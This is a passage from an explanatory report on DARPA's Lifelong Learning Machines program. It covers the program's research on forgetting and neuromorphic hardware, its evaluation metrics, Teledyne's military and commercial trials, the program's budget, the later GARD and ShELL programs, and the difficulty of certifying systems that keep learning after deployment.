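Other components connect to this cycle. One detects a change of task and triggers sleep, and another scores how dangerous a situation is so that the system can favor safe situations when it rehearses. The design lets researchers test one component at a time, as SRI did in its experiment on the timing of sleep.

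Maxim Bazhenov's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego found that a sleep-like phase can make networks more resistant to forgetting. Teledyne's group continued the sleep research, bringing in researchers from that university to work on its own sleep-inspired component. In 2022, the two teams were preparing a joint paper on sleep-like replay for object detection.

### Neuromorphic hardware

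A lifelong learner has to update its weights on the device where it runs, which takes more memory and energy than running a frozen network. Kudithipudi and colleagues see neuromorphic chips as a promising answer. An ordinary computer moves data back and forth between the memory and the processor. Neuromorphic designs imitate nervous systems, often by keeping memory and calculation close together, so they suit learning rules in which each connection changes using only information available at that connection. Several forms of metaplasticity, including two from Kudithipudi's own group, use such rules and don't need a signal that the task has changed.

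They may also help with a second hardware problem. Chips save energy by storing weights with low precision, but this can make a network forget very quickly, because each new lesson may overwrite much of what a connection stored. Biological synapses face a similar limit, with a precision of at most four or five bits over long periods. They seem to compensate by changing in stages, so that a signal's effect is temporary unless the signal is repeated.

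The review cites a machine version in which each weight has one of two values and a hidden number that measures how firmly that value is set. The network learned complex datasets one after another without forgetting the earlier ones.

L2M seems to have supported this line of work more than it started it. Dhireesha Kudithipudi co-wrote a report on learning in brain-like networks with Sandia National Laboratories in 2017, before the L2M contracts began. In 2019, she published a hardware architecture for lifelong learning, based on neuromodulation, with Anurag Daram and Angel Yanguas-Gil of Argonne, and all three later contributed to the program's evaluations. In *Check out our new article biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines*, she traces her belief in learning from natural intelligence to her early days in neuromorphic computing and thanks L2M for "facilitating the discussions".

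### Did the metrics become a standard?

New and colleagues wrote their specification because the program had to score very different systems uniformly. Baker and colleagues reviewed existing methods and found that the wider field had no agreed standard for comparing lifelong learners across environments. They listed rival measures, including average accuracy over all tasks, comparison with a system trained on every task at once, and the time needed to reach a set score.

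Some lifelong-learning measures have the same names as the program's metrics but did not originate with it. David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato published forward and backward transfer measures for classifiers in 2017, before L2M's teams started work, so a later paper that reports "forward transfer" may not have drawn on the DARPA program at all.

The calculations also differ. CORA, a set of reinforcement-learning benchmarks that Powers and colleagues published in 2021, measures forward transfer as a change in performance relative to an agent that acts at random, while L2M usually reported a ratio. Rises from 1 to 20 and from 50 to 69 are both gains of 19 points, but their ratios are 20 and 1.38. Scores under the two systems can't be compared without the original data.

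There is little sign that the five metrics displaced these alternatives. They take considerable effort to use, because a laboratory has to train a separate expert for every task and repeat whole lifetimes to get a stable average. They also assume that experience divides neatly into tasks. The NeuroData group noted the same weakness in its own framework for measuring learning, writing that "in biology, there are no tasks".

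The network of researchers lasted better than the measuring system. In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) extended lifelong learning to groups of machines that learn separately and share what they have learned. Seven of its authors, including Siegelmann, had worked on L2M's evaluation paper or its biology review. This overlap is good evidence that the program helped hold a research community together, although DARPA also funded later work on shared learning.

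### Continual learning for large models

Large language models made many more people aware of the problem of networks that stop learning once they are deployed. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in terms that L2M's founders would recognize. According to the paper, a system that does keep training risks catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn.

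Their proposed solution differs from most L2M systems in its focus on agents, which use a language model to act in settings such as websites, games and operating systems. Besides parametric memory, which consists of the model's own weights, an agent can keep a record of past events or a store of facts and look them up when needed. Adding an entry to either doesn't overwrite a skill in the weights, so the agent avoids one cause of forgetting. But the agent still has to find the right entry, and a growing store may strain limited resources, a problem L2M didn't measure.

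The resemblance to L2M is not good evidence of influence. Zheng and colleagues compare their survey with eight earlier ones on lifelong learning, but not with Kudithipudi and colleagues' review, and for the biological perspective they cite a 2019 review by Parisi and colleagues. The program's metrics could still be useful for agents that store what they learn in notes. Baker and colleagues treated each system as a black box and looked only at its scores, so these agents could take the same tests as agents that store what they learn in their weights.

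Some researchers think the weights themselves should keep changing. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind the continual backpropagation algorithm. He also objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual.

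Continual backpropagation addresses loss of plasticity by regularly resetting a small number of a network's least useful units, which keeps the network able to learn. Forgetting is a separate problem. A network that can still learn could lose its old skills, as happened with several L2M systems that learned new tasks quickly while getting worse at old ones. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion adjustable values that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. A convincing test would have to show that old skills survive at something like that scale.

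### What researchers have said about the program

No outside researcher appears to have published an explicit assessment of L2M as a whole. The available judgments come from participants and vary with the occasion. In their final report to the government, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues call their self-supervised drone a "significant breakthrough", but they also describe the work as a first step and recommend more research on learning in highly complex environments.

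Kudithipudi and colleagues are more reserved in their biology review. They consider lifelong learning largely unsolved and describe many of the biologically inspired methods as small demonstrations of single abilities. Later in 2022, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS held a tutorial with the program's name, *Lifelong Learning Machines*. Kudithipudi (2022) spoke in *Approaches* about what engineers can learn from biology. According to the tutorial's abstract, there are numerous new methods, but "a substantial gap remains" between artificial and biological networks.

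## Military uses and later defense programs

DARPA justified L2M largely by military need, but most documented uses of its results are trials or plans. The best-documented uses come from one contractor, Teledyne, which also supplied the performance figures.

### Teledyne's trials and products

Teledyne tried Uncertainty-Modulated Learning, the method behind its drone, in several projects outside L2M. The most clearly military project used it to recognize targets in synthetic aperture radar images, which aircraft and satellites can make at night and through cloud. Teledyne started with a recognition system developed under an earlier DARPA program, Target Recognition and Adaptation in Contested Environments (TRACE). It kept the neural network that extracts features from each image and replaced the final stage, which names the target.

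The tests covered different seasons, regions and backgrounds, as well as familiar targets in new configurations and objects the system had never seen. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues report that the new version did better in these conditions. It also attached an uncertainty value to each answer, so an operator could see which ones to doubt.

The summary of transfers to government programs lists an accuracy gain of "up-to 30%" in new conditions. The radar results use a different measure, the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of targets from other objects. If the 30 percent refers to that measure, it could mean a rise from 0.60 to 0.78, which would still leave many mistakes. The gain is in robustness to new conditions, and the radar figures don't measure forgetting.

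A second trial, in DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning program, involved predicting when another neural network would be wrong. Teledyne recorded activity in the network's middle layers as the network processed its training images, and Teledyne's algorithm learned what normal activity looked like. For new images, the algorithm used activity in the same layers to estimate whether the network's answer was correct. These estimates were right about 80 percent of the time.

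That could be a useful warning system, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing the network's own accuracy. If the network was right on 80 percent of the new images, a program that always predicted "correct" would do equally well. The experiments ended early, before the team could try to improve the result.

In the commercial recycling trial, the earlier classifier was about 92 percent accurate on 10 kinds of object and 64.0 percent accurate on 27, according to slides from DARPA's October 2021 workshop. Teledyne's method reached 88.1 percent on the same 27. Teledyne trained both classifiers on the full set of 27, so the comparison shows that its method is more accurate with many categories, but doesn't test whether the sorter could learn them one after another.

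### How ready was the technology?

Aguilar-Simon and colleagues rate each use on the technology readiness scale, which NASA devised and the Pentagon also uses. The scale runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in real operations. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory, and at level 5 they work together in realistic conditions. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 7 a prototype works in its actual operating environment. At level 8, a finished system has passed its qualification tests.

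| Use | Status | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| Radar targets, error prediction and other government work | Trials | 4–6 |
| Detecting unfamiliar conditions in two other DARPA programs, ACE and SESU | Candidates for transfer | 4 |
| Sorting recyclables | Trial for a product in development | 6–7 |
| Astrocyte vision software | Transfer into a commercial product | 7 |

The contractor assigned these ratings itself, in a report that also invites government agencies to discuss further uses. The rating for object recognition rose from 5–6 at the October 2021 workshop to 6–7 in the July 2022 report, which cites the sorter's tests under "operationally relevant conditions". A conveyor belt is a real working environment, but much more orderly than a battlefield. Astrocyte's rating is a little odd for a product on sale, because level 7 describes a prototype. The rating may apply only to the new algorithm,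 and it doesn't show whether customers were using that algorithm.

At the workshop, Teledyne also said that it was testing the system on a SkyRaider, a small drone made by its sister company Teledyne FLIR, and that the algorithms could run in real time on a compact Nvidia processor. Tests on the drone would have taken the work beyond simulated flight. The final report's list of transfers doesn't include the SkyRaider.

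### What the other teams had in mind

The other groups' workshop talks describe possible uses more than actual transfers. SRI wanted to apply its StarCraft system to command and control, and to intelligence and surveillance. It planned to move the system from StarCraft to military simulators such as OneSAF, which the US Army uses to model battles. It expected the system's readiness level to rise by mid-2022 and was still looking for partners in both areas.

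Argonne worked on a more specific application, recognizing types of radio signal. Its design copied the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning. Each connection could take only three values. Angel Yanguas-Gil reported that the design learned from a few examples and handled several tasks without forgetting, and estimated that the processing component would need only about 2,000 to 5,000 transistors. Modern processors have billions, so a circuit that small could fit in almost any sensor. Argonne suggested using it in nuclear reactors and other extreme environments, where sending data out for retraining is difficult.

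Johns Hopkins APL, the program's evaluator, also has related military work. Its lifelong learning page lists a 2022 paper on defending ships with reinforcement learning and a 2023 paper on classifying maritime satellite images. The listing shows that APL sees a connection, but not that L2M funded either paper or that either one reuses the program's methods.

### What the government has reported

DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $19.0 million for L2M in fiscal year 2018, $16.1 million in 2019, and a request for $16.2 million in 2020, for a total of $51.3 million. The full cost was probably higher, since the main contracts ran into 2022.

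All of this money came from the budget for basic research, which makes the modest readiness levels less surprising. In 2019 DARPA moved L2M from a mathematics and computer science project to one on electronics for the era after silicon chips stop steadily shrinking.

The 2019 document lists only plans. For 2020, DARPA wanted a first system with all five of the program's "core capabilities" and evidence that combining capabilities gave a significant improvement over systems focused on one. The teams did build combined systems, but the evidence that combining capabilities helps is mixed, as Teledyne's test of its sleep-like component showed.

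DARPA's program page marks L2M as complete but lists no results. DARPA no longer maintains the page, which still describes what the program "seeks" to develop.

The budget document names one successor, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which DARPA described as "expanding on technical challenges encountered in the Lifelong Learning Machines program". The document doesn't identify those challenges, but one was probably that an enemy could teach something false to a machine that learns from whatever it encounters in the field. GARD's stated goal was to protect machine learning from deceptive data and deliberate attacks, not to develop machines that learn during operation. It had $6.1 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $17.2 million for 2020.

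### Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning

Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL) is the later program closest to L2M in subject. DARPA opened it to proposals in 2021, while L2M was still running. L2M's systems each learned alone, and ShELL was meant to study what happens when many of them learn at once and exchange what they have learned.

Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others' Experiences* (2021) describes a plan in which a ShELL project would start with a large number of identical AI agents and send them into different situations. Each agent would adapt to its surroundings and share the results with the rest. DARPA wanted to reward each agent for its performance on its own tasks, unlike in ordinary distributed training, where many computers split one task to finish it sooner.

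Researchers had to decide which knowledge was worth sharing, when and how to send it, and where to do the computing. If they chose badly, a wrong lesson learned by one agent might spread to all of them. The limits on computing and communication also made the work closer to field conditions than L2M's tests had been. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers ask for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* notes that lifelong-learning algorithms typically needed server farms or other heavy hardware, and rarely had to work with poor communications.

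The projects were small, with DARPA offering up to $300,000 for a six-month feasibility study and up to $700,000 for a year of proof-of-concept work. Aurora's *Program aims to develop lifelong learning agents that share knowledge* (2021) announced one contract, for algorithms that account for limited communications and hardware. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt engineer leads DARPA project to enable AI machines* (2021) announced another, a $1 million award to a team led by Soheil Kolouri, with Hamed Pirsiavash of the University of California, Davis. Both announcements came at the start of the work, so they describe aims but report no results.

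Kolouri and Pirsiavash later joined Soltoggio and colleagues in their 2024 paper on shared learning, which proposes two ways to measure its benefit. One is how much better a group of agents performs than a single agent after the same amount of time. The other is how much sooner the group reaches a given level of performance. If one agent needs 100 hours to master a set of tasks, ten agents that divide the work perfectly would need 10 hours. If they need 20, they achieve only half of the ideal speedup. If they need 8, they have gained more than the division of labor alone can explain, perhaps because one agent's skill gave another a head start.

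That paper uses fictional agents to illustrate the desired behavior, then reviews methods that might produce it. Yunhao Ge and Laurent Itti, who co-wrote it, also worked on the system for sharing knowledge between learners described in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023). This research is still a long way from a group of military machines teaching one another.

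ShELL is linked to L2M mainly by shared ideas and people. Soltoggio and colleagues, several of whom had worked on L2M, credit it with improving the understanding of lifelong-learning algorithms and metrics. Their co-author Benjamin Epstein was the contact for L2M's 2021 workshop. These links do not show that any ShELL project reused an L2M system.

The connection is even weaker for DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* program (2021), which aimed to develop "machine learning-based introspection". Teledyne's uncertainty tracking also lets a system monitor itself, but this similarity is not evidence that it influenced LINC.

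### Approving a system that keeps learning

Testing may be a bigger obstacle to military use than the algorithms. Engineers usually test a model after training and then deploy it unchanged, but a lifelong learner keeps changing, so its test results may no longer apply. Soltoggio and colleagues write that such systems need evaluation during deployment, on multiple tasks, with additional measures of forgetting and transfer.

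The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing before fielding and further testing when a system changes afterward. That is manageable for a software update every few months, but much harder to apply to a drone that adjusts its stored templates several times in one flight.

L2M's results suggest that the worry is justified. Eleven of the 18 tested configurations reliably got worse at old tasks. Even a system with a good average can have bad individual cases, so someone approving a particular machine needs to know whether that machine has lost old skills. UPenn's final search robot had an average performance maintenance of 4.4, with a standard deviation of 11.3. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the robot's simulated lifetimes ended with a net loss of old skill.

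A vehicle that learns on board can skip the slow cycle of central retraining that Pilly called unacceptable, but its core capabilities still need rechecking. L2M's evaluators did this by switching learning off and testing every task, which is easy in a simulator, but a drone on a mission can't repeat everything it has learned. It could carry labeled test images, though these would cover only the conditions that engineers had anticipated.

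One partial remedy is to restrict what can change. Teledyne's radar trial used a new final classifier but left the feature extractor unchanged, and a similar design could confine both the learning and the retesting to one component. Another is to monitor the system for likely errors, as Teledyne's error predictor did, though that predictor was wrong one time in five, which is too unreliable for certification. APL has also developed CLAMP, an algorithm that estimates a learning agent's capabilities from its performance data.

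The argument for letting systems adapt after deployment is that test results can become invalid even if the system is frozen. Baker and colleagues assume that deployed systems will encounter inputs and tasks they weren't trained on. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues warn of "day-1 failures" in target recognition, when conditions in the field differ from those the designers expected. A frozen classifier approved after tests on summer images may be less accurate in winter than it was in testing.

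This argument is correct but incomplete, because L2M's metrics use a single-task expert as the baseline. A full case would also require a comparison with the practical alternative, a frozen system that is updated every few weeks or months and faces the same changing conditions.
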